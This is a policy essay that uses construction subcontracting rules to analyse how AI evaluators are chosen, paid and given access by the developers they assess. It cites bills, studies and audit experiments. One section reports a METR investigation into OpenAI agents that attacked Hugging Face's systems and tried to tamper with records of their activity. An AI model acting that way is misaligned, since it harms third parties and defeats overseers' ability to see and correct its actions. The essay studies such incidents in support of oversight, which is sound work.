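# Nominated subcontractors as a model for AI evaluators chosen by a regulator or buyer

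## Nominated subcontractors and attendance in construction, and the parallel with AI evaluation

A nominated subcontractor is a specialist firm that a building project's client selects and the main contractor must hire. The main contractor may not have wanted the firm, but must still let it onto the site and provide help such as scaffolding, hoists, lighting and storage space. The building trade calls this help attendance.

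Outside evaluation of AI models is similar to this arrangement. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or checks its developer's safety practices. It can do little without the developer's help, because the developer controls the model. If the developer also picks and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer content. A regulator or a buyer (a public body or company that purchases the system) could choose the evaluator instead. The developer would then have to give access and support to an organisation it did not select. How much independence this would give the evaluator is an open question, but construction contracts at least cover the practical arrangements in detail, including who supplies the electricity and who pays when helping the subcontractor costs more than expected.

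### Who contracts with whom on a building site

The client, whom construction contracts usually call the employer, signs one main contract with a main contractor, who undertakes to deliver the whole building. The main contractor then subcontracts most of the physical work. Fleming (2021), in *Subcontracting*, a guidance note for British surveyors, says a project can have up to 100 subcontractors, who do as much as 85–90 per cent of the work by value. This is largely because of specialisation. In *Subcontracts*, the construction lawyer Gould counts 16 trades in the 1922 edition of the standard method of measurement, the surveyors' rulebook for describing building work, and more than 300 in the 1988 edition.

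Each subcontract is a separate agreement between the main contractor and one specialist. Because the client is not a party to it, the client has no ordinary contractual claim against the specialist under the doctrine of privity of contract. As Gould explains, a client with a leaking roof cannot sue the roofing subcontractor under the main contract and has to pursue the main contractor. Payment also passes through the main contractor, and the roofer cannot sue the client for its price even if the main contractor goes bankrupt.

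Four arrangements are possible, and they differ in who chooses the specialist and who signs with it.

A **domestic subcontractor** is the ordinary case. The main contractor selects the firm, employs it and answers to the client for everything it does.

With a **named subcontractor**, the client influences the choice but leaves the appointment to the main contractor. Designing Buildings' *Nominated subcontractor v named subcontractor* describes a version in which the client lists acceptable firms in the tender documents, and the main contractor later invites prices from those firms and appoints one. From then on the firm is in effect a domestic subcontractor. Gould describes another form, in which the main contractor may add firms to the list. Fleming describes a procedure in which the client names a single firm before the main contractor has priced the job, which comes close to nomination.

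The client chooses a **nominated subcontractor**, and the main contractor signs the contract with it. Designing Buildings lists several reasons for doing this: the specialist may have helped with the design, the client may want a very specific result or have an existing relationship with the firm, or a component may take so long to arrive that the client has to secure it early. Under the Hong Kong Housing Authority's *Articles of Agreement and General Conditions of Nominated Sub-contract* (2013), for example, the Authority nominates the firm, the main contractor employs it, and a separate clause rules out any privity of contract between the firm and the Authority.

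A **direct contractor** works on the same site as the main contractor but has its own contract with the client and none with the main contractor. The client chooses, instructs and pays the direct contractor, and can sue it.

Standard contracts differ on who bears the consequences when a nominated firm fails. Under FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2010), the international federation of consulting engineers' form for projects with development-bank finance, the main contractor is as responsible for a subcontractor's acts and defaults as for its own. Fenwick Elliott's *Contract Corner*, a law firm's commentary on the FIDIC forms, stresses that this includes subcontractors the client nominated. Under South Africa's JBCC forms, according to Pinsent Masons' *JBCC*, the client bears any change in the cost of finishing the work if a nominated firm defaults or becomes insolvent and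 its subcontract ends. The main contractor bears the cost of a default by a firm it selected itself. Gould doubts that a client who nominates can ever shed the risk completely, because some liability usually remains however ingenious the drafting.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the specialist | Who signs with the specialist | Who answers to the client if the specialist fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic subcontractor | Main contractor | Main contractor | Main contractor |
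| Named subcontractor | Main contractor, from the client's list | Main contractor | Main contractor |
| Nominated subcontractor | Client | Main contractor | Main contractor under FIDIC; under the JBCC forms the client bears the extra cost |
| Direct contractor | Client | Client | The specialist itself |

### A nomination step by step

Before inviting bids for the main contract, the client's surveyor often draws up a bill of quantities, a list of all the work with descriptions and amounts, against which each bidder writes prices. Bidders cannot sensibly price a lift installation if the client intends to choose the installer, so the surveyor enters a placeholder called a prime cost sum. The Society of Chartered Surveyors Ireland's *Agreed Rules of Measurement* (2024) defines this as a sum for work by a nominated subcontractor or for goods from a nominated supplier. It differs from a provisional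 sum, which covers work that nobody can fully foresee or define when the tender documents go out. The client may know quite well what work a prime cost sum covers, but the main contractor does not choose who does it.

Every bidder includes the same prime cost sum, so bidders compete only on what they add to it. RISM's *Malaysian Standard Method of Measurement for Building Works* (2025), the rulebook of Malaysia's surveyors, treats the sum as excluding the main contractor's profit and attendance and requires the bill to provide for adding both. The Society of Chartered Surveyors Ireland breaks the additions down further, with profit as a percentage and separate items for the main contractor's own charges for employing the specialist (including overheads), general attendance, and each piece of special attendance.

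According to Designing Buildings' *Sub contractor*, the client then usually negotiates a price with the specialist and, once they agree, instructs the main contractor to appoint the firm. This can happen before or after the client signs the main contract.

Under the JBCC forms, as Pinsent Masons explain, the main contractor may refuse a nominated firm if it has a reasonable objection, or if the firm will not sign the subcontract or does not comply with the tender requirements. Some contracts let the client override an objection by indemnifying the main contractor, which means promising to cover any losses the firm causes.

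Once the main contractor and the specialist have signed, the agreed price replaces the placeholder. In an invented example, a client reserves €200,000 for a lift, and the winning bidder adds 2.5 per cent profit and some fixed charges. The client later agrees a price of €212,000 with the lift installer.

| Illustration: a lift installation | In the winning bid | After the client settles the price |
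|---|---|---|
| Lift installer's price (prime cost sum) | €200,000 | €212,000 |
| Main contractor's profit at 2.5% | €5,000 | €5,300 |
| Main contractor's overhead charges | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| General attendance | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Special attendance | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Total in the main contract | €218,000 | €230,300 |

The main contractor's profit rises with the price of the lift, but the attendance items stay the same because the contractor's costs for the scaffold and power supply do not depend on that price.

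After signature, the main contractor manages the nominated firm's daily work, although it had no say in choosing the firm. Under the Hong Kong Housing Authority form, the firm must follow the main contractor's instructions and work to a programme that the main contractor writes and can revise. If something delays the firm, it applies for new completion dates to the main contractor, which decides what is fair. The main contractor can also deduct money from what it owes the firm. The Authority, as client, keeps some direct rights. Its contract manager can order changes to the firm's work, and the firm must provide a bond in the Authority's favour. Clients elsewhere often ask the specialist for a direct warranty for similar reasons.

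### General and special attendance

The Society of Chartered Surveyors Ireland defines attendance as work or services that the main contractor provides to assist or facilitate a specialist, and divides it into two kinds.

General attendance is the use of shared facilities that the main contractor has on site for its own purposes. The Irish rules include the following under this heading:

- welfare facilities for workers
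- temporary roads and hard-standings (firm surfaces for vehicles and plant)
- standing scaffolding and standing power-operated hoists
- temporary background lighting and water
- space for the specialist's own offices, plant and materials

The word "standing" means that a lift installer may use a scaffold that is already up, but cannot demand a new one as general attendance. Such sharing costs the main contractor fairly little, and one lump sum per specialist covers it.

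Special attendance is help that one particular specialist needs and that the main contractor would not otherwise provide. Each piece gets its own line in the bill, with enough detail for a bidder to put a price on it:

- a temporary access road, with the traffic it must carry and its width
- waterproof covered storage, with the floor area and any heating, lighting, ventilation or power it needs
- a power supply, with the phase and the maximum electrical load
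- scaffolding, with the area the specialist has to reach
- unloading, hoisting and distributing, with the size, weight and destination of each item
- specific temperature and humidity levels
- handling and disposal of waste

A lift installer would probably want a dry store for the machinery, a heavy electrical supply, a scaffold inside the shaft and a crane to lift the motor. A bidder could not price any of these from the words "reasonable assistance" and would need details such as the electrical load in kilowatts or the weight of the motor in tonnes.

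If the surveyor leaves an attendance item out of the bill, the specialist usually pays for it. Under the Irish rules, special attendance that the bill does not list counts as already included in the prime cost sum, so the specialist has to provide it out of its own price. The Hong Kong Housing Authority is harsher, requiring the nominated firm to supply its own water, lighting, power, watching and attendance unless the main contract provides otherwise. The main contractor must still light any area where the specialist works in darkness, for everyone's safety, and give reasonable facilities for putting up sheds and workshops.

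A specialist is entitled to roughly the help listed in the contract documents. The specialist is the most likely to know in advance what it will need, so a sensible client talks to the lift installer before inviting bids for the building. This also helps the client on price, because bidders price the listed items while they are still competing for the job. They no longer have that pressure to keep the price low if a forgotten item turns up six months into construction.

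### Why an evaluator would be closer to a direct contractor

In classic nomination, the specialist's contract is with the main contractor. If AI evaluation copied this unchanged, the evaluator would be under contract to the developer. The regulator or buyer would pick the evaluator, but the developer would set its timetable, give it instructions, rule on its requests for more time and pay its invoices, perhaps after deductions. The contract would restore most of the dependence on the developer that the regulator's or buyer's choice was meant to remove.

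For this reason, the evaluator in this model contracts directly with the client. The model borrows the client's choice of specialist and the main contractor's duty of attendance from nomination. In law, though, the evaluator looks much more like a direct contractor than a nominated subcontractor, and the useful precedents are the clauses that require a main contractor to help a firm with which it has no contract.

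One such clause, in FIDIC, requires the main contractor to allow "appropriate opportunities for carrying out work" to the client's own personnel, other contractors employed by the client, and the staff of public authorities. The duty applies where the main contract specifies it or where the Engineer, who administers the contract, gives an instruction. The help may include use of the main contractor's equipment, temporary works and access arrangements. Such an instruction counts as a variation, a formal change to the contract, to the extent that it delays the main contractor or causes it unforeseeable costs. A main contractor who knew when bidding that other firms would need the hoist has to absorb the cost of sharing it, but has grounds for a claim if the client brings in a new firm unexpectedly halfway through.

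The Society of Chartered Surveyors Ireland's paperwork requires the bill of quantities to describe any work by firms that the client engages directly, and to list the main contractor's obligations towards that work and the "forbearances" it requires. A forbearance is something the main contractor must tolerate or refrain from doing. For example, it may have to keep its own crew out of the lift shaft for a fortnight. The category is useful for AI too, since an evaluator may need a developer to leave a model unchanged during testing.

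In the lift illustration, a direct contract would take the €212,000 out of the main contract, and the client would pay it to the installer. The main contractor would keep the €11,000 for general and special attendance but lose its €5,300 profit on the lift and the overhead charge for managing the installer. The client might save a little money, but it would take on a job that the main contractor used to do, because it would have separate contracts with two firms that have no contract with each other. If the scaffold went up late, the installer would have to bring its contract claim against the client, which would then have to recover what it could under the main contract.

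### How the roles map onto AI, and where the parallel is weak

The regulator or buyer corresponds to the client, the developer to the main contractor, and the evaluator to the specialist. The site corresponds to the model, the computers it runs on, and the developer's records about it. Attendance is the access and support the developer has to give.

The main contract has no single counterpart in AI evaluation. A buyer could write a cooperation clause like FIDIC's and a priced list of attendance into its purchase agreement with the developer. But the size of the sale limits the buyer's leverage, and a developer with plenty of other customers can decline the terms. A regulator normally buys nothing from the developer, so the duty to help the evaluator has to come from legislation or from a condition on some permission the developer needs. Legislation can bind a developer that would never have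 agreed to the terms, but the developer has not priced the help in a competitive bid, and a statute is less likely than a bill of quantities to specify exactly what help is required.

The most serious weakness in the parallel is that the two specialists have different roles. A lift installer adds to the main contractor's work. The main contractor cannot hand over a ten-storey building without a working lift, and under nomination it also earns a percentage on the installer's price, so it has good reasons to put up the scaffold on time. Their disputes are mostly about money and sequence, and both still want the lift to run. An evaluator judges the developer's work, and its report may delay a release or lose the developer a sale. Better access makes the evaluator more likely to find problems.

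A developer that is confident in its model might welcome an evaluator it did not choose, because a good report from that evaluator should carry more weight with customers and governments than one from an evaluator it did choose. But the evaluations that matter most are those of the developers with the most to fear from them, and these developers have the least reason to help.

In construction, the Engineer, rather than the nominated subcontractor, judges the main contractor's work. Under the FIDIC conditions the Engineer can reject work, materials and plant, even after failing to object to them earlier, and can audit any part of the main contractor's quality assurance system. If the client wants to replace the Engineer, the main contractor may object with reasons, and the client must consider the objection fairly but need not accept it. An AI evaluator's function is much closer to the Engineer's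 than to a lift installer's, but the evaluator needs more help. An engineer can learn a good deal by walking round the site, whereas an evaluator sees only what the developer gives it access to. The evaluator therefore does an inspector's job but needs attendance as a specialist subcontractor does, and none of the four site arrangements was designed for that combination.

Poor attendance is also harder to spot in an evaluation than in construction. If the main contractor never provides the power supply, the lift does not move, and everybody on site knows it. An evaluator with too little access can still deliver a report, but it will contain fewer findings. A reader may take that as good news about the model unless the evaluator records what it asked for and did not get.

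Finally, construction contracts by default make the specialist supply whatever the documents leave out. This is workable because the specialist can usually get what it needs elsewhere, for example by hiring a generator or a crane. An evaluator cannot get an unreleased model from anyone but the developer, so the same default would stop its work. An AI version would need the opposite default, with the developer providing whatever the evaluation reasonably requires, even if nobody listed it.

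## How AI evaluators depend on the developers they assess

Outside evaluation of AI models mostly works without a client in the construction sense. The developer decides whether to bring in an evaluator, picks one and agrees the terms with it. This gives the developer four ways to influence the result:

- choosing the evaluator
- paying it
- controlling what it can see and test
- controlling what it may publish

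An evaluator can be free of some of these dependencies but not others. One that takes no money from a developer may still rely on that developer for every file it reads, and one with excellent access may not be free to publish its findings.

### Four forms of dependence

Evaluators usually get to examine a model because its developer wants them to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for more rigorous outside audits, describes participation as voluntary and limited to a few developers. The evaluators are a handful of specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

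Developers' own policies tend to let them decide whether outsiders test their models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's published safety framework provided for outside testing of a model's dangerous capabilities only if the company judged that a release called for deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such policies, gave OpenAI's 25 per cent for third-party replication of evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, holds that the right mix of outside assessment depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability threshold and how much expertise the company has in-house. These factors are sensible, but the developer decides how to weigh them.

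The US government has recently pushed for more audits of AI companies but has left the choice of auditor to the companies. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies' leaders agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the accord is nonbinding and that the deadline for hiring external safety auditors is the end of December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire the auditors themselves, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

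Letting developers choose their evaluators can skew results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose one organisation tests thoroughly for help with cyberattacks and another is best at testing for political bias. A developer worried about its model's hacking ability can hire the second, whose report will be accurate but will leave out hacking, the most important issue.

An evaluator paid by the developer it assesses has a reason to want the next contract, which may affect how it words a finding or how hard it presses for a missing document. Developers can also compensate evaluators in kind, for example with free use of their models. Evaluators that refuse developers' money have mostly needed philanthropic support. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes this support as too unpredictable and too small, and proposes a common fund paid for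 by developers instead.

Access determines which questions an evaluator can answer. An evaluator with black-box access (the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs) can check whether the model refuses a dangerous request, but not whether the company's staff would notice if a copy running inside the company began to misbehave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems and operating environments. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough.

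Developers can also grant access selectively. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can boost findings that suit them through the access they give evaluators and through what they feature in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside a model to describe its testing. Some alarming results can suit a developer because they make the model look powerful, so a developer's influence does not always push towards reassuring conclusions.

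A developer can control what is published about an evaluation through a confidentiality agreement or a right to redact, or because it writes the system card where most readers will see the evaluator's results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes, as a partial remedy, that evaluation reports state who the auditor is, what it examined and how, what resources it could use, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Readers could use this information to decide how much to trust a report, but the evaluator would still need the developer's agreement to do the work.

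### Who evaluates and who pays in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. It mapped 519 evaluations in total.

Developers did 68 per cent of the evaluations internally, or about 350, which leaves roughly 165 that were not done internally. The study describes the visible third-party layer as thin, with the same outside organisations recurring across developers. Some developers fund organisations that help to evaluate their models. The evaluators' money comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

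Developers have to test their own models constantly, just as a main contractor checks its own concrete, and many of these tests are routine, so the 68 per cent is not in itself a sign of trouble. The small amount of outside evaluation matters more for independence. If an evaluator works for four developers and one of them stops inviting it, the evaluator loses a large part of its relevance and perhaps of its income. But an evaluator that several developers want may find it easier to refuse bad terms from any one of them. The mapping cannot show which effect is stronger.

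Evaluators funded by foundations have less reason to please developers, because a foundation usually has no model to sell. But an evaluator that relies on one or two large funders may struggle to survive if their priorities change, and it may then have to turn to developers for money.

The study's main limit, which it acknowledges, is that it could trace only the links that evaluators and funders disclose. Any undisclosed payments from developers would mean that evaluators depend on them more than the study shows. Because the study counts evaluations reported in system cards, which developers write, it misses any outside evaluation that a developer chose to leave out. The count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as weeks of expert testing. Finally, the study maps ties but does not measure whether they change evaluators' findings. Evidence on that comes mainly from other industries,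 including experiments in which an outside body assigned the auditors.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The terms of one investigation in the summer of 2026 are public in unusual detail. During an internal test at OpenAI in July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, before its own investigation had finished. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

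OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on 7 July onwards. The investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and METR's answers deal with the order of events, how the agents worked together, how they reasoned about joining the attack, and their attempts to tamper with records of their activity.

METR's assignment excluded several related matters, including earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI was investigating the incident, and the fixes it planned. It also excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's own report, which drew partly on METR's work and which METR did not see before publication. Readers could therefore learn a lot from METR about what the agents did in one week of July, but little about whether OpenAI had dealt with the problem properly.

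**Time.** The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, which brought the total to six:

- 29–31 July: the visit as first planned
- 5–6 August: a return to clarify how OpenAI had put together the datasets, which METR had queried in its first report, and to run more experiments
- 15–16 August: another return, with a more comprehensive set of transcripts, because METR's second report had noted that the data was incomplete

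The extra visits improved the evidence considerably, and METR credits OpenAI for them. They also show how much METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR found gaps in the evidence it had received, reported them, and received more. If OpenAI had declined, METR could only have recorded the gaps in its report.

The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted. Some relevant activity was missing from both. The material was far more than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

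METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but it did accept free credits for using OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface (API). It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also gave the investigators unusually high rate limits so they could get through the data quickly, which implies that they used OpenAI's own models for at least part of the reading.

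The credits are closer to what builders call attendance than to a fee. They cannot pay salaries, and METR needed them for this job much as a lift installer needs a heavy electrical supply. But $400,000 is a large sum for a non-profit to find elsewhere at short notice, so refusing a fee did not make METR financially independent of OpenAI for this investigation.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

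One restriction limited how much METR could publicly quote from the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 raw snippets. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others, marking them as such. OpenAI also removed some figures.

OpenAI commented on more than confidentiality, and in response METR made corrections and edited for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Any careful author would make some of these changes after comments from someone who knows the facts. But such edits are harder for readers to assess than redactions, because a change of emphasis is not visible in the published text.

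METR discloses in a footnote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting ...".

The wish to stay on good terms with companies is an ordinary conflict of interest. The worry about discouraging future investigations is more public-spirited, and even an evaluator with no interest in its own survival might share it. Both arise because a developer can refuse the next investigation. If a regulator could send in an evaluator even if the developer objected, a frank report would be less likely to prevent later investigations.

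### The case for and against METR's arrangement

METR stands by its substantive claims on the questions in scope despite these trade-offs. It argues that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. It also says OpenAI was forthcoming, with staff answering questions and gathering data during an unusually busy period and the company sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR regards the exercise as an excellent precedent for outside investigation of such incidents.

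There are good reasons for this view. No law obliged OpenAI to accept METR on these terms, so the realistic alternative in August was probably OpenAI's own account alone. The published findings were not flattering to the company. METR also disclosed much more than many evaluation reports do, including the credits, the redaction right and its own mixed motives, so readers can take the conflict of interest into account when they judge the report.

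Leicht, a critic of evaluation organisations, worries more broadly that evaluation results will lose support as instruments of policy the more they look like part of developers' public relations. On this view, even an accurate report can do some harm if it gives a developer credibility it has not earned. METR's engagement is open to this criticism in one respect, since OpenAI could point to an outside investigation even though that investigation never included OpenAI's remedies.

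*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and rejects the basic approach. It argues that evaluation organisations accept that companies may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. It says the burden of proof should lie with the companies, especially as evaluators admit that their tests cannot show that a system is safe.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders with a complaint more closely related to how evaluators are appointed (ARI, 2026). They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments to transparency but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want audits to be mandatory and independent.

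These objections call for different remedies. Letting a regulator choose the evaluator and compel access would largely answer ARI's complaint and ease Leicht's suspicion of collaboration, but it would do little about the burden of proof. Even an independently appointed evaluator cannot prove that a model is safe, and whether the model may be released in the meantime is a separate decision for lawmakers.

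### Who appoints and pays under the FRONTIER Act

A developer can still choose its own auditor when an audit is compulsory. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill to regulate frontier AI at federal level in the United States. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July. The July text provides for two kinds of outside review, depending on the developer's size.

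A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation. This federally licensed firm must continuously assess whether the developer's framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and set out their methods in advance.

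The licensed verifier resembles a named subcontractor in construction. The government decides which firms are acceptable, and the developer picks one of them and signs the contract. Licensing should keep out incompetent firms and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still choose the licensed firm it expects to be easiest to work with.

The section on licensed verifiers has no pay clause of its own. It leaves pay to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding transparency, which the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. Those regulations could repeat the ban on payment by results or go further, but such a ban would solve only part of the problem. If, for example, a verifier earned $2 million a year whatever it concluded, no single finding would change its fee, but it would lose the whole amount if the developer hired a competitor the following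 year. The section sets no fixed term of appointment and has no rule against replacing a verifier after a critical report.

Several of the bill's provisions discourage leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out not to meet the acceptable level of risk, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives a verifier a strong reason to put problems in writing. But the threat may feel remote, because a failure has to be discovered before anyone can act on it, while contracts come up for renewal regularly. Victims could not easily sue a lax verifier either, because the bill gives licensed firms immunity for catastrophic harm except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury.

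The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment at any time, for example to reproduce earlier findings or after a serious incident. The official could require either the developer to obtain the assessment or "a licensed IVO" (the bill's abbreviation for a verification organisation) to prepare it. This wording might allow the government to choose a firm other than the one the developer retained, which would be the closest the bill comes to selection by the client.

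The July text gives the developer much less discretion over access and publication than OpenAI had with METR. The developer must give the verifier timely access to what it reasonably needs, and the verifier must describe any material limits on that access in its report. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot ask for changes of emphasis in a finished report before the government reads it. The developer may redact the public version on listed grounds, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must explain each redaction. Federal or participating state officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it.

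The drafters evidently foresaw that verifiers might lose their independence from the industry. They would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the market for verifiers and on any threats to that independence.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the July bill's sponsors, has since put forward a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, is not a formal sponsor of the new one. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in this area, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues do not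 report who would hire or pay the verifier under the revised version, so the rules on appointment and payment described here come from the July version.

Of the competing federal proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead embed government evaluators inside the companies. Developers would then no longer choose their evaluators, but the evaluators would still have to obtain access and might depend on the government of the day in other ways.

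### The Illinois audit requirement

State audit law matters more if Congress does not preempt it. Illinois's SB 315, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes, requires a large frontier developer to retain an outside auditor every year for an "independent audit" of its compliance. The developer must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

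In Illinois, as in the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, the developer retains the auditor. A developer must therefore be audited but can still choose who does it. This improves on voluntary evaluation, where a company can avoid scrutiny by inviting nobody. The word "independent" restricts which firms qualify, but the clause does not let the state appoint the auditor.

The audit is also limited to compliance with the statute, including the duty to follow a published framework, and does not assess whether the framework is any good. A developer that makes modest commitments and keeps them may therefore pass an honest audit easily.

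### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations set out terms that would strengthen evaluators' position inside AI companies. Several companies had just called for embedding outside evaluators, which means letting them work within the company with access similar to that of its staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomed these calls and listed five conditions: independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people who run or work for evaluation organisations, which stand to get some of the work.

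The table compares these conditions with METR's engagement and with the July bill's licensed verifiers.

| Form of dependence | METR at OpenAI | Licensed verifier, July FRONTIER Act | AI Evaluator Forum letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | OpenAI brought METR in | Developer chooses from firms with a federal licence | No condition on who chooses; companies should embed several evaluators |
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 of free credits | No specific pay rule; regulations on conflicts and funding to follow | Companies may pay, but not according to findings; funding should survive unwelcome results |
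| Access | OpenAI set the dates in scope and supplied the data | Legal duty to give what is reasonably necessary | Same as highly privileged employees, except for sensitive third-party data |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything not public | Report goes to government; developer may redact the public version on listed grounds | Evaluator has editorial control; time-limited redaction on listed grounds |

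The letter would help most with access. Evaluators could use the relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments, and could talk to staff one to one. Under such terms, METR could have searched the underlying records itself and might not have had to ask how OpenAI had assembled its datasets.

The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control over what they publish and to be able to speak directly to company boards. Companies could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. This is much narrower than OpenAI's right to remove anything that was not public. But intellectual property can be interpreted broadly. It was OpenAI's reason for the limit of thirty snippets, and a company could probably impose a similar limit temporarily under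 the letter's terms.

The letter's conditions on money are stricter than a ban on payment by results. A company should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and funding mechanisms should assure evaluators of continued support if their conclusions are unflattering. The letter does not specify these mechanisms, and its conditions would still allow a company to pay its evaluator directly.

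None of the five conditions covers who selects the evaluator. Embedding several organisations with different expertise would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly reviewer, and the letter encourages evaluators to make their disagreements public, but the company could still choose every member of the group. The protection from retaliation mentions lawsuits and loss of funding, and it is unclear whether it would also apply when a company declines to invite an evaluator back. METR's footnote raised a concern about whether developers would let outside investigators in next time. A guarantee of funding would not have removed that concern, since METR took no fee from OpenAI.

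## What happened in other fields when auditors were assigned instead of chosen

The best evidence on assigned auditors, meaning those chosen by a regulator, a lottery or another outside body, comes from factories in India and local governments in Italy. Both used to choose their own auditors. The United States considered a similar change for credit ratings, and England has made one for the approval of tall residential buildings, with long delays in the early years.

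### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential for pollution. An auditor visits each factory in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

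The court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but the system still worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

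Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
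| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat a random 20 per cent of readings |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, called back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned the most. Late that year the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

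Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas. In 73 per cent of cases, the reported figure was between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. It also removed nearly 70 per cent of the average gap between the pollution auditors reported and the pollution back-checks found. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement itself changed their behaviour, because it largely rules out the explanation that the experiment attracted more honest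 firms. The result is less certain in direct comparisons of these firms' reports with back-checks, which rely on far fewer readings.

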